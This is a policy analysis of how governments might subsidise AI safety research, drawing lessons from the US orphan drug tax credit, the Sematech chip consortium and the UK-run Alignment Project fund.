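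A company applies to the FDA's orphan products office for a designation, with evidence of how many patients there are and a scientific reason to think the drug could work. The credit covers certain costs of human testing between designation and approval (Yang 2022, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, master's thesis). It excludes laboratory work before the trials, most testing abroad, and testing that a government or charity paid for. The credit has no base, so a company claims it on every eligible dollar. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit gets no cash and has to carry it forward.

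A company can't claim both this credit and the general research credit on the same dollar. A similar rule for a safety credit would give companies less reason to relabel ordinary AI research as safety research. The general credit is already worth about 7.6 cents on an extra dollar of research, so a company would gain about 17 cents by moving that dollar to a 25% safety credit, instead of 25. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a credit that companies could claim on top of existing tax breaks.

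### New trials for rare diseases

Yin took 1,171 diseases from a list kept by the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient group. Of these, 1,023 stayed below the limit of 200,000 patients throughout the study and 148 stayed above it. Yin used trade publications to count the new drug trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. The more common diseases show roughly what would have happened to the rare ones without the Act.

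| | New trials a year, 1981–1983 | New trials a year, 1984–1994 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4 times |
| 148 commoner diseases | 19 | 70 | 3.6 times |

Trials for more common diseases grew more than threefold without the Act's help, so much of the growth for rare ones would probably have happened anyway. Using a statistical model, Yin estimates that the Act led to 68% more trials for rare diseases than there would otherwise have been. If every trial cost the same and companies claimed the 50% credit on all of them, the Act produced about 80 cents of new testing per dollar of credit. The credit alone would have produced less if exclusivity and grants caused part of the increase.

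The estimate assumes that trials for both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. In absolute numbers the growth was similar, at 61 a year for rare diseases and 51 for more common ones. Yin had only three years of data from before the change, when trials for rare diseases were already growing faster in percentage terms, from 7 to 16 against 15 to 24. The comparison would also exaggerate new research if companies moved money from more common diseases to rare ones. Arbel, who wants a safety credit to change how companies divide their budgets, would consider that shift a success.

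In the first three years, trials for rare diseases ran 182% above what Yin would have expected, but the increase later shrank by more than half. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials roughly doubled and then dropped back. Yin infers that companies were mostly testing compounds they had already shelved. The increase was much more persistent for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but the 2006 draft included only nine of these, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

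The published article, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008), also finds a lasting increase only for the more prevalent rare diseases. This is because a credit reduces a company's costs but doesn't increase its sales. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to test. With a 50% credit the company pays $50 million, so a drug that would earn $80 million becomes worth testing, but one that would earn $20 million does not.

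### Making common diseases rare

By June 2003 the FDA had designated 1,228 orphan drugs. About 40% were for subgroups of long-recognized diseases, including 286 for subgroups of diseases that were too common to qualify as a whole. A subgroup can make medical sense, for example when a drug works only in patients with a certain gene. But a company can also choose one just to get below the 200,000-patient limit. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label for other conditions, so the company can still sell it to patients outside the subgroup.

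Yin calls this practice balkanization and illustrates it with Spheramine, which had orphan status for late-stage Parkinson's disease. The late stage is rare, though the disease as a whole is not. Yin suggests that the maker might have expected the drug to help all Parkinson's patients, but offers no evidence for this.

The strategy has a cost, because a company may not advertise off-label uses and so loses some sales. In Yin's model, a company gains from claiming a subgroup when

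*F*/2 > (1 − *λ*) × *P* × (*Q* − 200,000)

where *F* is the cost of the trials, *P* the price per patient, *Q* the number of patients the company could sell to, and *λ* the share of off-label revenue it keeps despite the advertising ban. The left side is the 50% credit and the right side is the lost sales. Suppose the trials cost $100 million, the drug sells for $1,000 per patient and the company loses a fifth of its off-label revenue. Each off-label patient then costs it $200 in lost sales, so a $50 million credit is worth having if there are fewer than 250,000 such patients, or 450,000 in all. With a 25% credit, the limit would be 325,000.

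The model predicts that companies will subdivide diseases just above the threshold but not very common ones. Yin found this pattern, with the share of trials devoted to rare subgroups rising steeply for diseases with more than 200,000 patients and falling steadily above 500,000. After the Act, trials for subgroups of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients grew 462% more than trials for subgroups of more common diseases.

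Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and HIV/AIDS, lost orphan status in the early 1990s as their patient numbers rose above the threshold. Trials for these diseases then fell by about 30%, while trials for their rare subgroups nearly quadrupled.

Prescription data support the same conclusion. After adjusting for the size of the approved patient group, Yin found that doctors prescribed drugs approved for a subgroup of a common disease more than three times as often as other orphan drugs. The FDA was also over 20% less likely to give these drugs a priority review, which it reserves for drugs that may work much better than existing ones. Yin would not expect this gap if companies had mostly been developing better-targeted medicines. The subgroup drugs were 32% less likely to be new molecules too, but better targeting could explain that, since a company can adapt an existing drug for a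 subgroup. In another test, Yin compared subgroups of common diseases with subgroups of rare ones before and after the Act, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Yin attributes about 25% of the trials the Act generated to balkanization. At least 10% were relabeled trials that companies would have run anyway. The other 15% were new trials, but Yin thinks they should not have received the subsidy because the drugs' markets were too large.

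Companies also found more than one use for the same drug. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of the program's first 25 years or so, found that at least 14 discontinued products had returned as orphan drugs and that at least 9% of orphan drugs had become blockbusters. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* reported sales of $5.4 billion for the cancer drug Revlimid, the top-selling orphan drug. High sales do not prove that a company would have run the trials without help, but the credit does not depend on how well a drug sells.

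### How carefully the FDA checked

Unlike a tax inspector, an FDA reviewer knows the science and sees the application before the company claims any money. The reviewers' workload had grown by the time congressional auditors examined it, from 185 applications for orphan status in 2008 to 527 in 2017. That year the agency had a backlog of 138 applications that had waited more than 120 days.

GAO's *Orphan Drugs* (2018) examined 148 reviews of applications from late 2017. Reviewers generally applied the same two criteria, the number of patients and the scientific rationale. But in 48 cases they had not recorded the drug's U.S. sales history, which could reveal that it already had a large market. Becker's Hospital Review's *GAO finds flaws in FDA’s orphan drug program* adds that 102 reviews lacked some background information and that the FDA approved 26 applications despite missing information.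 BioSpace's *FDA to Streamline Orphan Drug Designation Following Scathing Government Report* adds that reviewers sometimes seemed to have accepted the company's estimate of patient numbers.

These gaps in the records don't show how many drugs got orphan status without deserving it. The FDA agreed to fix them, and by February 2019 it had changed its forms and guidance and retrained its reviewers. Better records would not necessarily stop companies from choosing narrow subgroups, because a subgroup of 150,000 patients is still under the 200,000 limit. Some people GAO interviewed also objected that companies could collect incentives several times for one profitable drug. Many patient groups replied that without the incentives, companies would not test such a drug on people with rare diseases.

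### The 2018 cut

The best chance to measure the credit's effect separately from that of exclusivity came in 2018, when Congress halved the rate to 25% but kept the seven years of exclusive sales. House Republicans had wanted to abolish the credit. The Senate's first plan would have limited it for drugs already approved for common diseases (Brennan 2017, *Senate Tax Plan Seeks to Reform, Rather Than Repeal, Orphan Drug Tax Credit*). That limit would have addressed some of the abuse directly, but the final law cut the rate for everyone.

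The same law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made deductions worth less. The table shows what a profitable company paid for $100 of testing, leaving out the general research credit.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for a rare disease | $32.50 | $59.25 |
| Drug for a common disease | $65.00 | $79.00 |
| Rare as a share of common | 50% | 75% |

Testing a drug for a rare disease thus became 50% more expensive relative to testing one for a common disease. Drug developers and policy scholars still expected little effect on investment, according to BioCentury's *Not so bad*, because companies kept the stronger incentives and could still charge high prices for orphan drugs.

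Yang tested this on 17,205 cancer trials that began between 2010 and 2019. Trials for cancers below the 200,000 threshold rose 22%, from an average of 696 a year before the cut to 849 a year after it. Trials for more common cancers rose 20%. After adjusting for funding, type of treatment and patient group, Yang found a small relative fall in trials for the rare cancers, but it was not statistically significant.

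The result is too imprecise to show that the cut made no difference. Yang sorted the trials into 496 groups, averaging about 35 trials each, and estimated a fall of 2.45 trials per group, or about 7%. The margin of error runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 8%. The study also covers only two years after the cut, when companies were probably still running trials they had planned before it.

Other features of the study make an effect harder to detect. Government agencies, universities and other institutions funded 44% of the rare-cancer trials without company money, and the credit does not apply to those trials. Yang assumed that every drug for a rare cancer had orphan status, without checking each one. Some trials for more common cancers probably covered rare subgroups that qualified for the credit, so the cut would have affected both sides of the comparison.

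In October 2017 the Treasury forecast that the credit's cost would rise from $2.3 billion that year to $15.3 billion in 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017). At half the rate, the 2027 cost would be about $7.7 billion if companies did the same amount of testing. Yang estimates the savings from the cut at about $30 billion over ten years.

### The credit or the exclusivity

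Before 2018 the effects of the credit and the exclusivity were hard to separate, because companies gained or lost both at once, as they did when six diseases outgrew the threshold. Congress also settled the definition of a rare disease in 1984 and extended exclusivity in 1985, so it is hard to tell from trial numbers which change companies responded to.

Yin attributes most of the response to the credit and leaves exclusivity out of the model, arguing that most orphan drugs could get patents and that exclusivity adds little to a patent because it blocks only the same drug for the same disease. But drug makers commonly name exclusivity as the most important incentive, according to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*. Yin's argument is weaker for drugs that take a long time to test, because a patent runs from the date of filing and may have few years left when the drug reaches the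 market, while the seven years of exclusivity start only at approval.

Yang cites a 2015 study that tried to isolate the credit's effect and concluded that a third of the orphan drugs developed over the previous 30 years would not exist without it. If all the drugs cost the same to test, each dollar spent on a 50% credit would have produced about 67 cents of new testing, and two-thirds of the money would have gone to testing that companies would have done anyway. Yang's own results neither confirm nor contradict this.

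Orphan status has since become more valuable in other ways. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, now negotiates the prices of some expensive drugs, but orphan drugs can be exempt. A 2025 law widened the exemption, which will cost Medicare nearly $10 billion over time, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025). These changes will make it even harder for future studies to tell whether new trials for rare diseases are due to the tax break.

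### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Companies do too little AI safety research for the public's good, as they do with research on rare diseases, and in both fields some of the companies that could do more are very rich. Arbel relies on this wealth to argue that the orphan credit redirected money that drug companies already had. But the credit may have mattered more to smaller firms. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Yang, the credit equaled only 0.3% of research spending in the early 1990s, and small drug and biotechnology companies appeared to receive a disproportionate share of it. If these companies responded partly because they were short of money, frontier developers would probably respond less to a similar credit.

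The patient threshold has no obvious counterpart in AI, because nobody can measure what share of a training experiment is for safety the way an official can count people with a disease. Drug companies exploited even that numerical test by choosing which patients to count. Under the broad categories that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with, an AI developer could similarly choose how to describe its projects. It could describe work to make a model more accurate as a project to prevent dangerous medical advice, claim the credit, and use the resulting method throughout its products.

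A developer would also lose less by doing so than a drug company does. A drug company that claims a narrow subgroup loses some sales because of the advertising ban, but a developer that labeled a method as safety research could still use it for anything. In Yin's formula, *λ* would be 1 and the right-hand side zero, so narrow labeling would raise profits however large the project's commercial value.

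Yin suggests charging drug companies a fee once off-label sales reach a certain level, but warns that the fee would discourage them from looking for genuine new uses. A similar fee on AI safety research would penalize techniques that turn out to be widely useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The FDA's role also makes it clear which costs qualify for the credit. The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027*, from December 2025, describes them as the costs of clinical testing that the FDA requires. An auditor can check a claim against the trial plan and the drug's orphan designation, and the eligible period ends when the FDA approves the drug. AI has no similar approval process, and the federal office that tests AI models is small.

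Even if Congress created an approval process for AI, a credit for required tests would mostly pay frontier developers to obey the law. A drug company has to run trials only if it decides to develop a drug, so subsidizing the trials can persuade it to start. A frontier developer would release its next model with or without the credit. A credit for voluntary research could still increase the total amount of research, but officials could then no longer use a legal requirement to decide which research qualifies.

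Exclusive sales rights suit AI safety research even less well. If one developer had the sole right to a safety technique for seven years, its rivals' systems would be less safe, whereas patients can still buy an orphan drug from the one company allowed to sell it, though perhaps at a high price. Licensing at a modest royalty, as Arbel suggests, would avoid that problem. The credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose for buyers of certified AI systems would also partly serve the same purpose as exclusivity, because it would reward a company only if its product met the standard.

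Without such a reward, a research credit may do little to encourage work that mainly protects people outside the company. That work earns the company very little, so it resembles research on the rarest diseases, for which Yin found only a brief response to a 50% credit. A project that returns 60 cents on the dollar would still lose money with a 25% credit. This weakens the case for using a credit to fund the topics that companies neglect most, such as risks from interactions among AI systems. A government might have to pay most of the cost of that research through grants.

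## Sematech: matching the research money of an industry

A government that funds research through grants can make companies pay part of the cost, as the United States did with much of its chip industry. By the mid-1980s American chipmakers had lost a large share of the market to Japanese competitors, and in 1987 a group of them formed a research consortium called Sematech. It soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department, which did not want its weapons to depend on foreign chips, paid about half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year until 1996.

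### How Sematech worked

Each Sematech member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Members also lent Sematech about 220 of the 400 technical employees at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each. Sematech tested manufacturing equipment, worked out common methods for judging it and passed the results to its members. It did not design or sell chips, and its members kept competing with one another and decided how much to spend on their own research.

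Sematech originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members meant to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, so Sematech moved money to the suppliers. By 1991 about 48% of the budget went to outside research, mostly contracts with equipment makers, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had turned into a source of cash for equipment companies.

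The American chip industry recovered, and Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year. But the dollar also fell sharply in those years, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to the microprocessors that American companies made. The recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of Sematech's effect.

### What happened to members' own research

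Irwin and Klenow asked whether members spent more on research than they would have without Sematech. They used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six members, and counted dues as research spending. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

Part of that gap could come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. So Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual level of research, previous year's spending, and age, and for industry-wide changes each year. Membership still lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. A reduction of 1.4% of sales means the six members spent about $300 million less in 1991 than they otherwise would have.

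This fall in spending could be good or bad. If 14 companies had each been paying to test the same machine, Sematech could test it once and every member would learn as much for less money. Or the members may have let taxpayers pay for research they would have done anyway, in which case the public bought nothing new. The government put in only $100 million a year, so replacing private money dollar for dollar could explain at most a third of the fall. If the estimate is right, the rest came from less duplication or from members doing less research.

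Irwin and Klenow favored the first explanation but concluded that it did not justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by pooling research should be willing to do so without one. They thought a subsidy made sense if Sematech got companies to pay for research with large spillovers, which each would rather leave to the others. But in that case, members' spending should have risen, by up to $100 million a year.

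Their model shows how little the public money may have mattered. A member's effective research is

*E* = *O* + (1 + *λ*)*θD*

where *O* is its own research, *D* is the dues of all members together, *λ* is the public money added to each dollar of dues, and *θ* is how much a dollar of Sematech research is worth to the member compared with a dollar of its own. With 14 equal members paying 1% of sales and a one-for-one match, Sematech's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales and its total spending by (28*θ* − 1)%. A fall of 1.4% implies that *θ* is about 0.086, so a dollar of Sematech research replaced less than 9 cents at each company, but about $1.20 across all 14.

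Without the match, a member would have paid 1% of sales to save 1.2%, so joining would have been barely worthwhile. Most of the members' savings came from the taxpayer.

The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang reran the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found that the published article had swapped two sets of results. One estimate, reported as a fall of about one percentage point, came out at almost zero. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, and only 11 had broad product lines like the members'. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the results less precise. Flamm and Wang think Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that this isn't enough to judge whether it deserved a subsidy.

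They also point out that sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies must each finish the same three preliminary projects before starting a project of their own. If the companies split the preliminary costs, each one's own project may become profitable. An inventor who can't charge every user what an invention is worth to them earns less than society gains, so a subsidy may be justified even if no knowledge leaks to competitors.

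Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Members' project records would show what they stopped doing when Sematech began and whether their projects had overlapped. Researchers would also need data on total research spending, including the public share, and on results such as production costs. If total spending held steady, public money had replaced private money, but if it fell while results held up, members had cut duplication. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to show anything. They also asked all 14 current and former members how Sematech had affected their research spending. Of the five that answered, three said their dues had come out of an unchanged research budget, two said Sematech had let them spend less, and none reported spending more.

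After federal funding stopped in 1996, Sematech's members paid more than they had before. By then Sematech was evidently worth the money to them, so the last years of public funding probably went largely to work they would have paid for themselves. It is less clear whether they would have founded it without help, since each company could have waited for the others to go first.

### How a match changes the price of research

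A one-for-one match halves what a company pays for a project, as the original 50% orphan drug credit did. A $10 million safety project then costs $5 million, so the match changes the company's decision only if it values the project at between $5 million and $10 million. When the government adds *m* dollars to each private dollar, the company pays 1/(1 + *m*) of the cost. A 25% tax credit is equivalent to one public dollar for every three private ones.

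Governments usually cap matching funds, and a cap can remove the incentive to spend more. If the limit is $50 million a year, a company that would otherwise spend $20 million gets its next dollar of research at half price. A developer that already spends $1 billion, roughly what Anthropic's safety research may cost, collects the $50 million and still pays full price for the next dollar. Sematech had the same weakness. Its members paid about 1% of sales in dues but spent roughly ten times as much on research in total, so another dollar of research in their own laboratories cost them the same as before.

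The company's half also has to be its own money, because if a company can charge its contribution to a government contract, the public pays for both halves. At least two Sematech members had included part of their dues in costs submitted for reimbursement, according to GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992).

One advantage a grant agency has over a tax authority is that it can refuse to fund a project that would go ahead anyway. A 2000 draft of economist Saul Lach's *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* works through the possible cases. The table applies them to a $10 million project with a one-for-one match, at a company that has another possible project costing $8 million.

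| Without the grant, the company would have | With the grant, the other project | Change in the company's own spending | Change in total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the project | Is unaffected | +$5 million | +$10 million |
| Dropped the project | Starts too, for example by sharing a new laboratory | +$13 million | +$18 million |
| Dropped the project | Stops, because staff are short | −$3 million | +$2 million |
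| Done the project anyway | Is unaffected | −$5 million | None |
| Done the project anyway | Starts, with the money saved | +$3 million | +$8 million |

The third row matters for AI because experienced safety researchers are scarce. An agency that checked only the funded project would count $10 million of new research when the true figure was $2 million. Officials also have to guess what a company would have done without the subsidy. Lach warns that because failures look like waste, officials may favor projects that are likely to succeed, which companies would often pay for themselves.

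### Grants to single companies

Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade typically paid half the cost of approved projects in the 1990s, and companies repaid the money through royalties if the project succeeded. Lach (2002) estimates that each shekel of subsidy led companies to spend an average of 0.23 more shekels of their own, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase would have been one shekel if the ministry had funded only projects that companies would otherwise have dropped, and nothing else had changed.

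Small companies added 11 shekels of their own for each shekel of subsidy, far more than the match required. If that estimate is accurate, the grants must have made other projects possible as well. Large companies seem to have cut their own research, though that result was not statistically significant. They received most of the money, which explains the low average.

The US Department of Energy runs a grant program for small businesses that requires no matching money. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many win. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital and raised its revenue and patenting. The effects were stronger for companies short of money.

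These first grants were worth up to $150,000. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million, but the larger grants had little effect beyond a modest gain in patents. Howell's *Analysis* of the program for the Energy Department (2019) found that the first grant helped young companies most, and that its effect on patents shrank by 20% with each award a company had already won. Howell's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the program seems to have displaced private money at larger companies that won many grants.

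Other work on the same kind of grant is less favorable. *Public financing of risky early-stage technology* estimates that each dollar of grant reduced a start-up's own research spending by about 16 cents. Total research still rose by 84 cents, well above the OECD's 40 cents for tax relief at large companies. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* used differences in how states matched the Energy Department's grants, and found that for every patent by a recipient, other inventors produced three more.

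How the agency chooses topics also matters. The US Air Force ran conventional competitions, in which officials specified the technology they wanted, and open ones, in which companies could propose anything useful. Howell and colleagues found that winning an open competition led to more patents, venture capital and military use, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect.

Frontier developers resemble the large Israeli companies and the repeat winners, so matched grants to them would probably add little research. The same money might add much more at small, young groups that study AI safety.

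### What an AI safety consortium could copy

GAO credited Sematech's success partly to the companies that led it. Their senior executives set priorities, and their engineers took the results back to their companies. Many members also discovered that their trade secrets were similar. An AI consortium could likewise borrow staff from developers and work on problems they all share, such as tests for dangerous abilities and tools for monitoring models. Independent testing companies could take the role that equipment suppliers had in Sematech. Dues of 1% of sales would have cost OpenAI about $131 million for 2025 with no cap, or $15 million under Sematech's cap.

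Letting the industry lead is riskier in AI than in chipmaking, because chipmakers suffered from their own manufacturing problems, whereas outsiders would bear much of the harm from an AI accident. Members of an AI consortium would tend to choose research that helps their products and to want results soon. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. In the early 1990s, Sematech officials objected when the Defense Department proposed supporting research that would take ten years to reach factories.

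The government could attach conditions to its half of the funding. Before releasing money in 1988, the Defense Department made Sematech promise to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research. A similar rule could reserve funds for neglected topics, such as how AI systems behave when they interact. The Alignment Project, through which governments and AI companies jointly fund research, already gives money to outside researchers.

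Two Sematech rules would be harmful in AI. At first, suppliers could not sell equipment developed with Sematech's help to non-members for a year. That gave companies a reason to pay dues, but delaying a safety technique would leave other companies' models less safe. The $1 million minimum for dues also kept small chipmakers out, and GAO suggested a cheaper form of membership for them. GAO also criticized Congress for setting no criteria for ending the subsidy, and suggested the government could reduce its share each year.

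### Permission to cooperate

Competitors that cooperate can break antitrust law, and an American company that loses an antitrust suit usually pays three times the damage it caused. In 1984, three years before Sematech, Congress relaxed these rules for joint research. Courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government in advance pays only the actual damage if it loses.

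Just Security argues that this procedure rarely suits AI companies because their safety cooperation moves too fast for formal contracts. Getting an opinion from the antitrust agencies can take months. The agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wants the agencies to state clearly which safety work is legal. But a consortium with a contract, a budget and its own staff could register as Sematech did, so these problems mainly affect informal cooperation.

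An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than joint research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Days later, a lawsuit accused those three companies and SpaceXAI of harming paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

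In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to the bill tracker PRIA, it would let companies that notify the Justice Department share information or agree to delay or limit AI work, but courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an antitrust exemption as part of a defense bill. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

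A research consortium could avoid most of this dispute by copying Sematech's limits and leaving prices, release dates and each member's own research out of its agreements. It could develop a test for a dangerous ability and share the results with every member. But without a new exemption, each member would be safer deciding on its own whether to hold back a model that failed the test.

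## The Alignment Project: governments and AI companies funding research together

In the Alignment Project, AI companies pay into a fund for outside researchers, whereas Sematech's members paid into a laboratory that worked for them. The AI Security Institute, a British government organization that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, decides who gets the money. It launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026.

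### How the fund works

The money comes from governments, companies and philanthropies. Backers at the launch included two British public research funders, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funds joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The February announcements do not give any other backer's share, so they do not show how much public money there was for each private pound.

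More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, and each had four weeks to improve its plan with a research sponsor, according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's guide for applicants. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, or about one applicant in 13. Grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million awarded averages £450,000 per project. Researchers can also get cloud computing and credits for using AI models.

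Recipients do not have to contribute matching funds. The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. This makes it harder for recipients to spend the money on something else, as many Chinese companies did with their grants. Payment in arrears could burden a small group with no savings, so the institute may pay one installment early in exceptional cases.

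One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to be safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues found that companies publish little on this topic. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The institute names the reviewers and the moderation board, not the advisory board, as the assessors, but a fund in such a small field needs clear rules for overlaps like this. Another grant went to Stanford physicists who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. They will also test whether their method makes training faster and improves performance, so even a project that experts chose for its safety value may help capability research.

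The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In October the government allocated the institute another £120 million, but that must also cover testing and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). A mathematician considering a move into alignment research may hesitate if the grants could stop after one round. A tax credit is more dependable because companies can claim it every year until the law expires.

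### Who chooses the research, owns it and sees the models

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project and got nothing back from the government. If it had spent the money on its own safety research under a 25% tax credit, the government would have paid it about $1.9 million. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it had no influence on which projects were selected and that its money let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. At the average grant size, the money paid for about 12 projects.

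What the gift paid for is therefore fairly clear, whereas statisticians have to estimate the effect of a tax credit. But some of the 12 teams might have found money elsewhere, and OpenAI could have taken the gift out of its own safety budget, as some Sematech members did with their dues. The gift also equals only about five hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

| | Tax credit for a developer's own research | Alignment Project | Grants run by a company |
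|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the projects | The developer, though the tax authority may check later | A government institute, with expert reviewers | The company |
| Who owns the results | The developer | Usually the researchers' institution | Depends on the company's terms |
| Access to AI models | Full access to the developer's own models | Cloud computing and credits for using models | Whatever the company offers |

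Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), an example of the last column, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

Ownership affects how far the results spread. A developer that claims a tax credit can keep a technique secret unless the law requires publication. Universities usually own what their staff invent, but academics build careers by publishing, so outsiders are more likely to learn of it. A government can also pay more for open results. A British program for AI datasets and automated laboratories covers up to 100% of costs if the results are open to everyone, but typically up to 50% for a commercial project, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations* (2026). A safety subsidy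 could similarly give less to companies that want to keep their results to themselves.

Developers have much better access to frontier models than outside researchers do. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs these models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should work on theory and unconventional ideas. This view suits OpenAI, which keeps control of who examines its models, but it is also largely true. A researcher with credits can send a model questions and read its answers, but usually can't see the internal workings that interpretability research tries to explain. The institute advertises priority access to top models for its own staff, not for the researchers it funds. So a fund like this can support new mathematics or economics, but it can do much less to replace developers' research on the newest models.

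The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security weaknesses in AI systems together and study the causes. It also asks Congress to fund interpretability through grants, prizes, promises to buy tools that do not exist yet, and tax credits for companies that do the research and customers who adopt interpretable systems. Federal agencies would favor interpretable systems in their own purchases. The memo proposes no amounts and no matching rate.

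The memo's case for public money is weaker for developers than for outsiders. It recommends putting interpretability on a federal list of priorities meant for research that industry is unlikely to do, but it also cites advances in interpretability by the leading AI companies. A tax credit for interpretability would therefore pay for a lot of work that companies already do, while grants to outsiders or agreements giving them access to frontier models would be more likely to produce additional research. The tax credit for customers and the purchasing preference would also both need a good way to rank companies' interpretability efforts, which the memo acknowledges nobody has yet.

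### Other joint funds

The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, has run similar programs. In 2019 it and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, close to a one-for-one match. Amazon had no part in choosing the projects. In 2023 the foundation and two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, started a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn from data.

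In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on its own gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization that will use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental alignment research. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the two sides first spoke. The Alignment Project announced its first grants more than six months after it opened for applications.

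Outside research can therefore get money from sources other than governments. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). A government that copied the Alignment Project might sometimes pay for projects that a philanthropy would have funded. But Resolution depends on one donor for now, and the British fund spread a much smaller sum over 60 teams. Even $160 million would cover only about seven weeks of Anthropic's safety spending, by the rough estimate from its compute figures.

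The largest joint project so far is only partly about AI safety. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect new biological threats and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will also work on biological risks that AI itself creates. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the contributions:

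- The government will provide £100 million.
- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical support.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are not giving cash and that the government has set no time period for its own £100 million. OpenAI's pledge is about 18 times its gift to the Alignment Project. One likely reason is that a pound of credits costs an AI company less than a pound.

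### What a pledge of computing is worth

The government says the lab has up to £300 million in backing, a figure that counts a pound of credits the same as a pound of cash. It has not tied its own money to the companies' pledges. If it had promised to match them, the amount the public paid would have depended on how officials valued the credits.

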